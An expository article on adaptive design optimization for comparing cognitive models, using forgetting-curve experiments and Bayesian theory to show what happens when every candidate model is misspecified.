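# Adaptive design optimization in cognitive modeling when every candidate model is wrong

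## How adaptive design optimization works

Adaptive design optimization (ADO) is a statistical method for choosing each question in an experiment based on the answers so far. The experimenter starts with a fixed list of mathematical models, each a theory of how people respond. Before every trial, a computer looks for the question whose answer should reveal most about which model is right. ADO belongs to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by their expected usefulness. Psychologists have used ADO since 2009 to compare theories of forgetting, of how people weigh a small reward now against a larger one later, and of how they choose between gambles.

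The generating process is the source of the answers, which may be a person, an AI system, or a program that a researcher wrote to stand in for one. The case for ADO is strongest when some model in the candidate set, the experimenter's list of models, matches that process. But psychological models are simplifications, so quite possibly none of them matches a real person exactly. ADO then uses its trials to distinguish between models that are all wrong, and whether it still does better than an ordinary experiment is an empirical question.

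### Why rival models fit the same data

A cognitive model usually has free parameters, which are quantities estimated from data. For example, a model of forgetting may fix the general shape of the curve but estimate each person's starting level and rate of loss. Free parameters make rival theories hard to distinguish because adjusting them can bring one theory's predictions closer to data generated by another.

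Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, showed the effect with two models of memory, one in which recall falls as a power of time and one in which it falls exponentially. When the parameters were confined to a narrow range, the power model predicted between 10 and 20 correct answers out of 100 five seconds after study, and the exponential model predicted between 25 and 45. Anyone could see from the plots that a test should fall between 2 and 7 seconds. When the parameters ranged as widely as they do in real studies, the predictions overlapped and nobody could find the best test by eye.

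A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it seems. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, proposed a check called landscaping and demonstrated it on four models of memory retention. The researcher generates artificial data from model B, sees how well model A fits them, and then repeats the test with the models swapped. If A fits B's data about as well as B does, a close fit between A and human data is poor evidence for A.

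If two models predict the same responses to a stimulus, testing a thousand more participants on it does not help tell the models apart. The experimenter has to find stimuli for which the models predict different responses, and these can be unusual. In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues searched by computer for the settings of a gambling task that would best separate three models of how people explore. In the task, a participant repeatedly picks one of three options, each of which pays out with its own hidden probability. Earlier studies mostly used moderate probabilities, but the search chose extreme ones, including a block in which two options always paid and the third never did. One of the three models has a parameter for the tendency to repeat or avoid one's last choice. Switching between two options that always pay gains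 a person nothing, so it is clear evidence of that tendency. When payoffs are unreliable, the same switch might be a search for a better option.

Experts do not reliably find such settings on their own. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study in which Balietti and colleagues (2018) asked specialists in economics and behavioral science to set two variables of an economic game so that competing models' predictions would differ as much as possible. The specialists' design cost more and was less informative than the one a computer found. The paper also cautions that optimization adds little when the data are very noisy under any design, or when the candidate models are few and easy to separate by hand.

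### The loop

ADO calculates which stimuli would be most revealing and repeats the calculation as the data come in. The experimenter first lists the candidate models and gives each a prior probability, usually the same for all. The experimenter also gives each model's free parameters a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before any data. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, built their parameter priors from the results of an earlier memory study. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, examined what happens when such priors are wrong but the models are right, a separate problem from the true model being missing from the candidate set.

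The priors turn every model into a forecast. For a possible design d (the stimulus, or any other setting the experimenter controls) and a possible response y, model m forecasts

p(y | m, d) = ∫ p(y | θ, m, d) p(θ | m) dθ

The formula averages the probability of the response over the possible values θ of the free parameters, weighting each value by its plausibility.

The computer then scores every available design by its expected information gain, the amount that the response should reveal, on average, about which model is right. Cavagnaro and his coauthors write it as

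I(M;Y|d) = H(M) − H(M|Y,d)

M is the unknown identity of the right model, and Y is the response that the experimenter has not yet seen. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(M) equals −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), summed over the models. It is zero when one model has probability 1 and largest when all are equally probable. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, so two equally probable models have an entropy of one bit. H(M|Y,d) is the expected uncertainty about the model after the experimenter has used design d and seen the response. It is an average over all possible responses, each weighted by how probable the models make it. The mutual information between model and response, I(M;Y|d), is H(M) − H(M|Y,d). H(M) is the same for every design, so the best design is the one with the smallest H(M|Y,d).

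ADO presents that design, the participant responds, and Bayes' rule revises the probabilities:

p(m | y, d) = p(m) p(y | m, d) / Σₖ p(k) p(y | k, d)

The result is the posterior model probability. Its numerator is the model's prior probability multiplied by the probability the model gave to the observed response. The denominator sums this product over every model k in the candidate set, so the posterior probabilities sum to one. The computer updates the parameter distributions within each model in a similar way. The posteriors then become the priors for the next trial, and the computer scores all the designs again.

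The Bayes factor expresses the same update as the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 3 for A over B triples the odds on A. For the memory experiments, Cavagnaro and his coauthors treated values from about 10 to 30 as strong evidence, following a scale proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The Bayes factor also penalizes flexibility. A model whose parameters allow almost any response spreads its probability over many responses, so it assigns little to the one that occurs.

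In a simulation from their 2009 paper, Cavagnaro and colleagues generated responses from the exponential model with fixed parameter values and let ADO choose one delay per stage, with 30 yes-or-no memory tests at that delay. The two candidates, the power and exponential models, each began with a probability of 0.5. ADO first chose a delay of 16.1 seconds. The simulated participant answered 7 of the 30 tests correctly, and the probability of the exponential model, the true one, fell to 0.35. ADO's choices are informative on average, but any single response can mislead. For the second stage ADO chose 96.4 seconds, where the exponential model predicts almost total forgetting and the power model predicts that some memory survives. No answers were correct, and the probability of the exponential model rose to 0.70. A third stage, at 96.8 seconds, again produced no correct answers and raised the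 probability to 0.98. ADO then chose 4.3 seconds. A version of the experiment that picked its delays at random needed six stages, or 180 memory tests instead of 90, to reach a probability of 0.90. Cavagnaro and his coauthors present these as typical runs and say that they repeated the simulations several times.

Standard ADO also picks the best next stimulus without accounting for how that choice affects later learning. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out that this greedy rule is slightly worse than planning the whole sequence, and they review newer methods that train a neural network beforehand to do the planning. Those methods train on data simulated from the assumed model, so they depend on the candidate set as much as the greedy rule does.

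### A worked example

For example, suppose two forgetting models, A and B, each have probability 0.5. The uncertainty about the model, H(M), is then 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. An experimenter can test a participant's memory for a word after a short or long interval. At the short interval, A predicts recall with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. At the long interval, A predicts 0.3 and B predicts 0.1.

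At the long interval, the probability of recall, averaged over the two models, is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the participant recalls the word, the probability of A becomes 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and the remaining entropy is 0.811 bits. If the participant forgets it (probability 0.8), the probability of A becomes 0.35 / 0.80, or about 0.44, and the entropy falls only from 1 bit to 0.989 bits. The weighted average of the two entropies is 0.953 bits, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.953 = 0.047 bits. The same steps at the short interval give 0.007 bits, so ADO tests the long interval.

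| Interval | Response | Probability of the response | Probability of A afterward | Entropy left (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Recalled | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.994 | 0.007 |
| Short | Forgotten | 0.45 | 0.444 | 0.991 | 0.007 |
| Long | Recalled | 0.20 | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.047 |
| Long | Forgotten | 0.80 | 0.438 | 0.989 | 0.047 |

Most of the gain at the long interval comes from recall, the less likely response. Recalling a word triples the odds on A (the Bayes factor is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3), while forgetting one shifts them only slightly toward B.

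The long interval also has the wider gap between predictions, 0.2 against 0.1, but information gain depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.1 differ by as much as 0.6 and 0.5 do, yet they would yield 0.014 bits, about twice as much. Near 0.5 a response is close to a coin toss under either model, so the difference is harder to detect. Rainforth and his coauthors equivalently describe expected information gain as how much knowing the correct model would reduce uncertainty about the response. At the long interval, that uncertainty is 0.722 bits for someone who does not know the model and averages 0.675 bits for someone who does. The difference is again 0.047 bits.

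If the participant recalls the word at the long interval, the probability of A becomes 0.75. The scores for the next trial are then 0.033 bits for the long interval and 0.005 for the short one, so ADO tests the long interval again. With these four predictions, ADO will always choose the long interval, whatever the probabilities of A and B. Real models have free parameters, and their predictions shift as the data narrow those parameters down, which is why the simulated run above moved from 16 seconds to 96 and back to 4.

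A related measure shows what the better stimulus is worth over many trials. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far one probability distribution's predictions lie from another's:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The sum runs over the possible responses. When the responses come from P, the KL divergence is the average number of bits by which each response favors P over Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If model A generates the responses, each test favors A over B by an average of 0.222 bits at the long interval and 0.029 bits at the short one. A Bayes factor of 10 corresponds to 3.32 bits, which takes about 15 tests at the long interval and about 114 at the short one. KL divergence is not symmetric, so if B generates the responses, each test at the long interval favors B over A by an average of 0.168 bits.

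Expected information gain is an average of KL divergences, with the posterior as P and the prior as Q. In the example, a recalled word at the long interval gives a divergence of 0.189 bits and a forgotten word gives 0.011. Weighting these by their predicted probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, gives the same 0.047. Any change in the model probabilities counts toward the score, including a change that favors the wrong model. Sloman and colleagues stress that the score measures how far the data should shift the probabilities, and that this shift brings them closer to the truth only to the extent that the assumptions behind the forecast are right.

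### Choosing among models and estimating one model's parameters

So far the unknown has been the model. Psychologists also use ADO when they have settled on a single model and want its parameter values for a particular person. The formula keeps its form, with the parameters Θ in place of M:

I(Θ;Y|d) = H(Θ) − H(Θ|Y,d)

*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes this second use. Delay discounting is the decline in a reward's subjective value as the wait for it grows. Each trial in such a test presents the choice that should most reduce uncertainty about the person's parameters.

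Choosing between models and estimating their parameters can call for different questions. Valentin and his coauthors give the example of a survey of political orientation. A pollster who wants to place each respondent on a left-to-right scale should ask moderate questions, because most people are near the middle and their answers to extreme questions provide little information. A pollster who wants to identify extremists on one side should ask polarizing questions. In the coauthors' gambling task, the best payoff settings for telling the three models apart also differed from the best settings for estimating any one model's parameters. They therefore split the session, using two blocks to choose a model for each participant and three more to estimate its parameters.

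When the goal is estimation, each parameter value makes a fixed prediction for each stimulus, and the data change only how probable that value is. In model choice, a model's forecast averages over its parameters, so it shifts whenever the parameter distribution does. Sloman and colleagues therefore call the models' forecasts a moving target. A model with the correct form can predict early trials worse than its rivals because its initial parameter distribution favored the wrong values.

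Each goal also depends on a different assumption about the truth. Researchers estimating parameters assume that their single model is correct, while those choosing between models assume only that one of the listed models is correct.

### Misspecification, and where the formula leaves it out

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes a single model as misspecified when no parameter value makes its response probabilities equal to the real ones. A set of candidate models is misspecified when this is true of every model in it. To count as a match, a model must fit all the stimuli with the same parameter values. For example, a forgetting curve with two free parameters can reproduce any recall rate at one interval, so its shape is tested only when the same parameter values must fit several intervals.

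Expected information gain, written out in full, has no place for this situation:

I(M;Y|d) = Σ p(m) p(y | m, d) log₂ [ p(m | y, d) / p(m) ]

The sum runs over every listed model m and every possible response y. Each term is weighted by p(m) p(y | m, d), so the formula takes its expectation over responses assuming that one of the listed models produces them. In the worked example, the forecast recall rate at the long interval can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how probability is divided between A and B. The forecast cannot match a third process whose recall rate falls outside that range.

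The second place is the posterior inside the logarithm. Its denominator, Σₖ p(k) p(y | k, d), again sums over the listed models only, so their posterior probabilities always add up to one. Suppose A gives the observed data a probability of one in a million and B gives them one in three million. From equal priors, A ends with a posterior probability of 0.75, the same as after one recalled word in the example. Both models may fit badly, but the posterior would be the same if A fit well and B still gave the data a third of A's probability. More data cannot fix this, because a model outside the list in effect has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so its posterior probability stays at zero.

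Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, also note that the assumed model determines both the belief update and the forecast of outcomes. A design can therefore score highly under a wrong model yet yield little information from real data. Cavagnaro and his coauthors acknowledged from the start that ADO's designs are optimal only for discriminating among the models in the set. They recommended the method for confirmatory work, after earlier studies have narrowed the field to a few strong competitors. This advice reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the strongest competitors can all be wrong.

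Rainforth and colleagues argue that misspecification, a problem for all statistical inference, is especially serious in adaptive experiments because researchers use the same wrong model to choose which data to collect and to interpret them. Their extreme example is linear regression, where the most informative observations for learning a line's slope and intercept always lie at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. This is efficient if the true relationship is a straight line. If it is a curve, the experiment collects no observations in the middle, and a straight line passes through the averages at the two ends, so the data can't reveal the error. Evenly spaced observations would have shown the curve.

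Some statisticians have tried to change the formula. Abdulsamad and his coauthors treat design as a game against an opponent who may replace the assumed process with the worst one within a set KL divergence of it. The solution raises the model's probability of each response to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating, which makes the data count for less. As α approaches 1 the ordinary formula returns, and as it approaches 0 every design looks uninformative. The experimenter has to pick α beforehand, in effect guessing how wrong the model is. Barlas and colleagues instead replace the response probabilities with a loss function that gives less weight to suspicious observations, and they use it both for updating and for choosing designs. When they tested it on locating two hidden signal sources from partly corrupt readings, their method found both sources and the standard method found neither.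 These changes help with outliers, wrong assumptions about noise, and processes close to the assumed one, but they do not supply a missing theory.

Researchers can use simulations to study what happens when every candidate model is wrong, by writing the generating process themselves and leaving it out of the candidate set. Because they know the true process, they can compute the KL divergence between it and each candidate, and check whether ADO or random stimulus selection led to the better conclusion. With human participants, the true process is unknown, so researchers have to infer misfit from indirect signs.

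One symptom is that different designs favor different models. Valentin and his coauthors randomly assigned 326 people to either their optimized gambling task or conventional versions of it. The model with the tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice best described 45% of participants in the optimized task and 14% in the conventional one. For a rival model, in which people drift between an exploring state and an exploiting state, the figures were 18% and 51%, respectively. Because assignment was random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed this much to begin with. People may change strategy with the reliability of the payoffs, which none of the three models allows for. One design may also measure better than the other, and the posterior probabilities do not distinguish between these explanations.

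A more direct check is to simulate responses from the winning model, using its fitted parameters, and compare them with what participants did. If the model cannot reproduce a clear pattern in the data, it is wrong in that respect, however high its posterior probability. The check can expose misfit only at stimuli that the experiment presented, which is a weakness in adaptive experiments, so Valentin and his coauthors suggest forcing some variety into the stimuli, even if that reduces the expected information. They also fixed their designs before each session instead of adapting them trial by trial, partly because they expected misspecification to do more damage in a sequential experiment.

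## Adaptive experiments on human forgetting

In the first ADO experiment with people, Cavagnaro and colleagues applied the method to a dispute about the shape of the forgetting curve. Recall falls steeply soon after learning and then levels off. Many mathematical functions have that general shape, and a century of research had not settled which one describes human forgetting.

### Three formulas for one pattern

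The candidate set held three models. Each predicts the probability p that a person recalls an item t seconds after studying it:

Power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)

Exponential: p = a e^(−bt)

Hyperbolic: p = a / (1 + bt)

In all three models, a is the probability of recall with no delay, and b sets the speed of forgetting. Under the exponential model, a person loses the same fraction of the remaining memories every second. Under the other two, the fraction lost per second shrinks with time, as b / (t + 1) for the power model and b / (1 + bt) for the hyperbolic.

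The choice of curve matters for theories of memory. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, mention two proposed explanations for a power curve. One is that memories consolidate, becoming more stable after learning. The other is that forgetting mirrors the way events occur in the environment.

For example, suppose all three curves start at a recall probability of 0.95 and pass through 0.50 at 10 seconds. These two conditions fix b at 0.268 in the power model, 0.064 in the exponential and 0.090 in the hyperbolic, which determines the predictions at other delays.

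| Model | Recall at 1 second | Recall at 10 seconds | Recall at 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Exponential | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The power curve drops fastest at the start and is highest at the end. Testing recall only at delays around 10 seconds doesn't show which curve is right. A 40-second delay is much better, but the power and hyperbolic predictions still differ by only 0.14. With 54 words tested at that delay, the standard error of the recall rate is about 0.06, so the gap is a little over two standard errors. In a real study, a and b are free parameters, which can narrow the gap further.

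Researchers had already tried testing more people, measuring memory at eight delays instead of five, and repeating their studies with different tasks and populations. The results conflicted and did not decisively favor any one model. In 1991 the psychologists John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen favored the power function. In 1996 David Rubin and Amy Wenzel fitted 105 two-parameter functions to 210 published data sets and counted how often each was among the ten best. Four functions did well: the logarithmic, the power, an exponential in the square root of time, and a hyperbola in the square root of time.

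### The 2009 experiment

Cavagnaro and colleagues closely followed the procedure of an earlier experiment by Wixted and Ebbesen. On each trial, an undergraduate saw six common one-syllable nouns, two per second, and had five seconds to rehearse them. Distractor words then appeared one per second, and the participant read each aloud, which kept them from rehearsing the list. After this interval, the participant had up to a minute to type as many of the nouns as they could remember. Only correctly typed words counted.

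At each stage, ADO chose the set of three retention intervals (the delays between study and test), all between 1 and 40 seconds, with the highest expected information gain. One participant then completed nine trials at each interval, each with a list of six words, for 54 recall tests per interval and 162 per person. After the usual update, the next stage began with a new participant.

The experimenters carried out four runs of five stages each, with 20 people in all, and shared no information between runs. Every run started with a probability of one third for each model and the same parameter priors, which came from the individual results of the Wixted and Ebbesen study. The experimenters themselves set the number of intervals and the number of trials at each. In principle, ADO could put all of a stage's trials at a single interval, but it would then need more stages, and so more participants,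 to cover the same number of intervals.

The four runs ended with these posterior model probabilities:

| Run | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The power model won runs 2 and 4. In run 2 the Bayes factor was 30.6 for the power model over the exponential and 10.4 over the hyperbolic. In run 4 the corresponding factors, calculated from the paper's table, were roughly 1,000 and 330. (The paper's text gives 0.992 for the power model in run 4 and seems to swap the two Bayes factors.) In runs 1 and 3 the power model came last, but no model won convincingly. The largest Bayes factor between any two models was 5.6 in run 1 and a little over 3 in run 3, both below the experimenters' threshold of 10 for strong evidence.

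Cavagnaro and his coauthors concluded that the results supported the power model more definitively than any other experiment they knew of, but that the two inconclusive runs tempered this conclusion. The runs were independent and started from the same priors, so their Bayes factors can be multiplied if one model is right for everybody. The product favors the power model over the hyperbolic model by about 250 to 1. Without run 4, it favors the hyperbolic model over the power model by 1.3 to 1, and the power model over the exponential model by only 2.4 to 1. Most of the evidence for the power model came from five of the 20 participants.

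The ordinary fits were no clearer, because the best-fitting curves of the three models described the data badly and often about equally badly. The recall rates were noisy, but no noisier than the models allow when each word is an independent chance event. The runs disagreed even though ADO had placed the tests sensibly, with intervals clustered where the fitted curves were farthest apart, at roughly 5 to 15 seconds and 35 to 40 seconds.

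### How two runs came apart

Runs 2 and 3 show how this happened. Both began with the same priors and therefore the same intervals of 1, 7 and 12 seconds. The power model predicts a much steeper early decline over these delays than the other models, and the first participant in each run forgot quickly, so the power model took the lead in both.

| Run | Stage | Intervals (seconds) | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
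|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1, 7, 12 | 0.584 | 0.107 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 11, 36 | 0.911 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 7, 12 | 0.543 | 0.173 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 9, 35 | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.566 |

For the second stage, ADO kept the one-second test and moved the longest interval to 35 or 36 seconds, where a power curve that has dropped early should still predict a fair amount of retention. The second participant in run 2 did remember a fair amount at 36 seconds, and the probability of the power model rose to 0.911. The second participant in run 3 remembered fewer words overall, especially at the longest delay, and the odds went from 1.9 to 1 for the power model to 5.8 to 1 for the hyperbolic. These 27 trials gave a Bayes factor of 11, which is strong evidence by the experimenters' own standard.

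The remaining three participants in each run changed the results little. The power model finished run 2 at 0.886 and the hyperbolic model finished run 3 at 0.507, both slightly lower than after stage 2. In both runs, the models ranked the same after two participants as they did at the end.

Cavagnaro and his coauthors thought that variability between participants was the likely cause. Performance at stage 2 differed between the two runs by almost as much as chance alone would plausibly produce. If people vary more than the models predict, noise can produce an extreme result that counts as evidence for the wrong model. They also pointed out that even a good design cannot guarantee that participants will produce data that discriminate between the models. More interestingly, they suggested that some people may really forget along an exponential or hyperbolic curve. Testing the same person at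 every stage would reduce the noise and reveal such individual differences.

The updating procedure probably made things worse. The parameter distributions after one participant became the priors for the next, as if the five people in a run shared a single value of a and a single value of b. If one person forgets faster than the previous one, the difference between them then looks like a bend in the curve.

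Suppose two people forget exactly as the power model predicts, with a = 0.95 for both, but b is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other. The slower forgetter is tested at 1, 7 and 12 seconds and recalls 83, 63 and 57 percent of the words. The faster one is tested at 1, 9 and 35 seconds, the intervals from run 3, and recalls 67, 30 and 16 percent. If we fit a single curve to both people's results, with 54 words at each interval, the best exponential curve makes the results about 20 times as probable as the best power curve does. A power curve steep enough to reach 16 percent at 35 seconds falls far below the slower forgetter's results at 7 and 12 seconds, and the exponential curve is a better compromise.

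So two people who each forget according to a power law can produce evidence for the exponential model. Neither model fits well (the exponential predicts about 51 percent at 9 seconds, when the true figure is 30), but the Bayes factor compares them only with each other. The 2009 candidate set may have been misspecified even if it included every participant's forgetting curve, because no candidate allowed participants in the same run to differ.

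*Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation* (2011), by the same three psychologists, compared only the power and exponential models and set ADO against two control methods that did not adapt the retention intervals to the responses. ADO distinguished the models decisively, clearly favoring the power model. The psychologists attributed part of this success to how ADO adjusted to individual differences. That supports the 2009 diagnosis, and the controls make this a fairer test of adaptive design than the four 2009 runs, which had none. But the experiment left out the hyperbolic model, which had finished first in one of the 2009 runs and second in the other three. It could therefore show that the power model beats the exponential, but not that people forget along a power curve.

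### Curves that were not on the list

Cavagnaro and his coauthors warned that ADO's designs are optimal only for the listed models. As an example, they noted that the retention intervals in their 2009 experiment might not be the best for comparing a power model with a logarithmic one.

The logarithmic model was a good choice of example because it did best in Rubin and Wenzel's survey. In this model, recall is a − b ln(t), and it stays at zero once the formula goes negative. Of the three candidates in 2009, only the power function was among the survey's top four. The exponential and hyperbolic functions among those four use the square root of time, while the versions in the ADO experiment use time itself.

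This omission could matter. The power curve from the earlier example predicts recall of 0.79 at 1 second and 0.50 at 10 seconds. A logarithmic curve through the same two points predicts 0.33 at 40 seconds, against 0.35 for the power curve. With 54 words per interval, the two are practically indistinguishable anywhere in the range that ADO could search. At ten minutes the logarithmic curve has reached zero, while the power curve still predicts 0.17, so an experiment meant to separate them would need delays much longer than 40 seconds. If people forgot logarithmically, data from ADO's designs would have strongly favored the power model over the exponential, and more data at the same intervals would have strengthened that result.

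Later work has made the omission look more serious. Radvansky and colleagues collected 916 data sets from 256 papers, covering materials from nonsense syllables to novels and delays from seconds to decades. They fitted a straight line and the four leading functions from Rubin and Wenzel's survey to each data set. They gave more weight to data sets with more observations and dropped 53 that none of the five functions fitted acceptably.

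The logarithmic function was the best fit most often, closely followed by the straight line and the exponential in the square root of time. The power function was the best fit least often. In a substantial share of the data sets, memory held steady or improved over the period tested.

This ranking is weaker evidence against the power function than it seems. The typical data set had only four retention intervals, and each function has two free parameters, so chance could easily decide which of two similar curves fitted slightly better. Across data sets, the fits of the power and logarithmic functions correlated at 0.98, and those of the two square-root functions at 0.99. Radvansky and his coauthors therefore treat the five functions as three families: logarithmic and power, the two square-root curves, and the straight line. If the power function fits slightly worse than the logarithmic one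 in many data sets, it will rank at the bottom even though it describes the data nearly as well.

The finding that no family fits best everywhere is harder to dismiss, because the best curve varied with the kind of study. Power functions tended to fit best when people had studied simple material once, and straight lines tended to fit best for complex material and for long delays. The longest delay averaged about 15 years in the data sets that a straight line fitted best, and about a year and a half in those that a power function fitted best.

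The 2009 task does not fit neatly into one of these groups. Its participants saw lists of unrelated words once, which suggests a power curve. But it also used very short delays and a distractor task, both associated with the exponential in the square root of time, a function outside the candidate set. These associations come from many different studies, and the survey describes its own explanations of them as speculative. Still, they make it doubtful that a single curve describes all forgetting. An ADO experiment on word lists may identify the best of its candidates for word lists at delays under a minute, but reveal little about how people forget a novel.

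Averaging is another reason to be careful about the power function, because a mixture of other curves can resemble one. Radvansky and his coauthors suggest that earlier studies may have found power curves for this reason. Suppose everyone in a group starts from perfect recall and forgets exponentially, half with b = 0.2 and half with b = 0.02. The group's average recall is 0.48 at 10 seconds and 0.22 at 40 seconds, but a single exponential curve through the 10-second average predicts only 0.05 at 40 seconds. The average has the steep start and long tail of a power function, although nobody in the group forgets that way. In the earlier example, with a different person at each stage, differences between people instead made power curves look exponential, so the direction of the error depends on who answers at which delay.

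Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Between the lines*, Peng, Logie and Della Sala (2026) had people read a short story and answer questions about it after various delays, which were 30 seconds and three days in the first of four experiments. A power function described forgetting more accurately than the alternatives, both for groups and for individuals. This result fits poorly with the survey, where forgetting of complex material tended to be linear. The survey's linear cases mostly involved much longer delays, which may account for the difference.

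Even when the power function fits better than its competitors, it can be visibly wrong. In *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, participants took recognition tests at four delays after studying items either deeply, by attending to their meaning, or shallowly. The experimenters fitted linear, power, exponential and logarithmic functions. In the first experiment, the power function fitted best in both conditions, explaining about 45 percent of the variance after deep processing and 44 percent after shallow processing. Yet in both conditions it tended to overpredict memory at 30 minutes and underpredict it at 24 hours.

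Noise alone would be unlikely to push both conditions in the same direction at the same delays, so the errors suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. The experimenters could see these errors because everyone's delays were fixed in advance and covered the whole period. An adaptive experiment comparing the same four functions would have tested delays where their predictions differed, which may not be the delays where all four fail to match the participants' data.

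## Simulated forgetting from a process outside the candidate set

In the 2009 simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues, the exponential model that generated the data was also one of the candidates. In *Adaptive Design Optimization for Model Discrimination under Model Misspecification*, an Ohio State University thesis, Sun (2012) kept the power and exponential models as the only candidates but generated the data from a different process, so ADO could not select the true model. Sun asked whether ADO would at least choose the candidate whose predictions were closest to those of the generating process, as measured by KL divergence.

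In one simulation, the two candidates made clearly different predictions, and the data came from one of two hyperbolic models. ADO favored the candidate more similar to the hyperbolic model that generated the data. In the other simulation, the candidates' predictions overlapped, and the data came from a weighted mixture of a power function and an exponential function. ADO favored the power model more strongly as the mixture gave more weight to the power function, and the same held for the exponential.

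The thesis's abstract reports these results only in words, without posterior probabilities, numbers of trials or parameter values, and it mentions no comparison with randomly chosen delays. It also doesn't give the delays over which Sun calculated the KL divergence. If they were the delays that ADO chose, the result is roughly what statistical theory predicts for any experiment with enough data. If they were a fixed range, the result is a real finding about ADO, because it could have come out differently.

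### Why the posterior settles on the nearest candidate

Each response multiplies the odds between two models by a Bayes factor, so the log odds after 500 trials are the starting log odds plus 500 separate contributions, the logarithms of those factors. If the true distribution of responses is Q, the average contribution of a trial to the log odds on A over B is

E[ log p(Y | A) / p(Y | B) ] = D(Q ‖ B) − D(Q ‖ A)

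The expected log likelihood ratio of A to B per trial is the KL divergence from the truth to B minus the KL divergence from the truth to A. As trials accumulate, the law of large numbers brings the observed average close to this value. The log odds then grow in proportion to the number of trials, so the odds grow exponentially in favor of the model with the smaller divergence. This holds even when neither divergence is zero.

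Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model is eventually confined to a particular set of one or more parameter values. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, identify that set as the values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth and prove that the probability of anything outside it shrinks exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

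Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin. If the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the posterior converges on 0.6, the value nearest to 0.5. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally far from 0.5, the log odds wander up and down with no trend, and the posterior swings forever between near certainty in one value and in the other. This example goes back to Berk.

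These results assume the responses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In an adaptive experiment, the stimulus depends on earlier responses, and the distribution of responses changes with the stimulus. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the standard result only to passive learning, in which stimuli are drawn at random from the distribution the researcher wants to make predictions about.

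### Nearest over which delays?

Economists have extended the theory to people whose actions determine what data they see. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the frequencies of the actions converge, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest average KL divergence, where each action is weighted by how often the person takes it. In ADO, the actions are the stimuli, so changing how often each stimulus appears can change which candidate has the smallest average divergence.

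The forgetting curves from the earlier comparison, which all start at 0.95 and pass through 0.50 at 10 seconds, show how this can happen. Suppose the hyperbolic curve is true and the other two, with fixed parameters, are the candidates. At 1 second, true recall is 0.87. The exponential model predicts 0.89 and the power model 0.79, so testing 54 words at that delay would typically favor the exponential by about 3 to 1. At 40 seconds, true recall is 0.21, while the exponential predicts 0.07 and the power model 0.35. The two errors are about the same size, but the power model has the smaller KL divergence because each recalled word is very unlikely under a prediction of 0.07. Testing 54 words at this delay would typically favor the power model by about 9 to 1.

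Which candidate comes closest still depends on the delays when the parameters are free. Suppose a hyperbolic process has a = 0.6 and b = 0.09, and each candidate uses the values of a and b that bring it closest. The exponential model is closest at 1, 7 and 12 seconds, the delays at which the human experiment began. The power model is closest at 1, 11 and 36 seconds, the delays that ADO chose next in run 2 of that experiment. However, the differences are small once the parameters can adjust. At the later delays, it would take about 4,000 memory tests to reach typical odds of 10 to 1 for the power model, so chance would matter more in an experiment of ordinary size.

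ADO complicates this because it chooses stimuli using the current probabilities, which the responses then change. Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which such a loop never settles. A monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 on average and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that demand follows a straight line, but considers only a range of lines that excludes the true one. Estimates from sales at either price make the other price look better, so the monopolist keeps switching. In the only steady pattern, the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36.

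An ADO experiment has a similar loop, with delays in place of prices and expected information in place of revenue. The delays may settle into a stable pattern or keep changing. Either way, they depend on the candidate models and the answers so far, and they need not match the range of delays the researcher wants to explain.

### The same participant in three experiments

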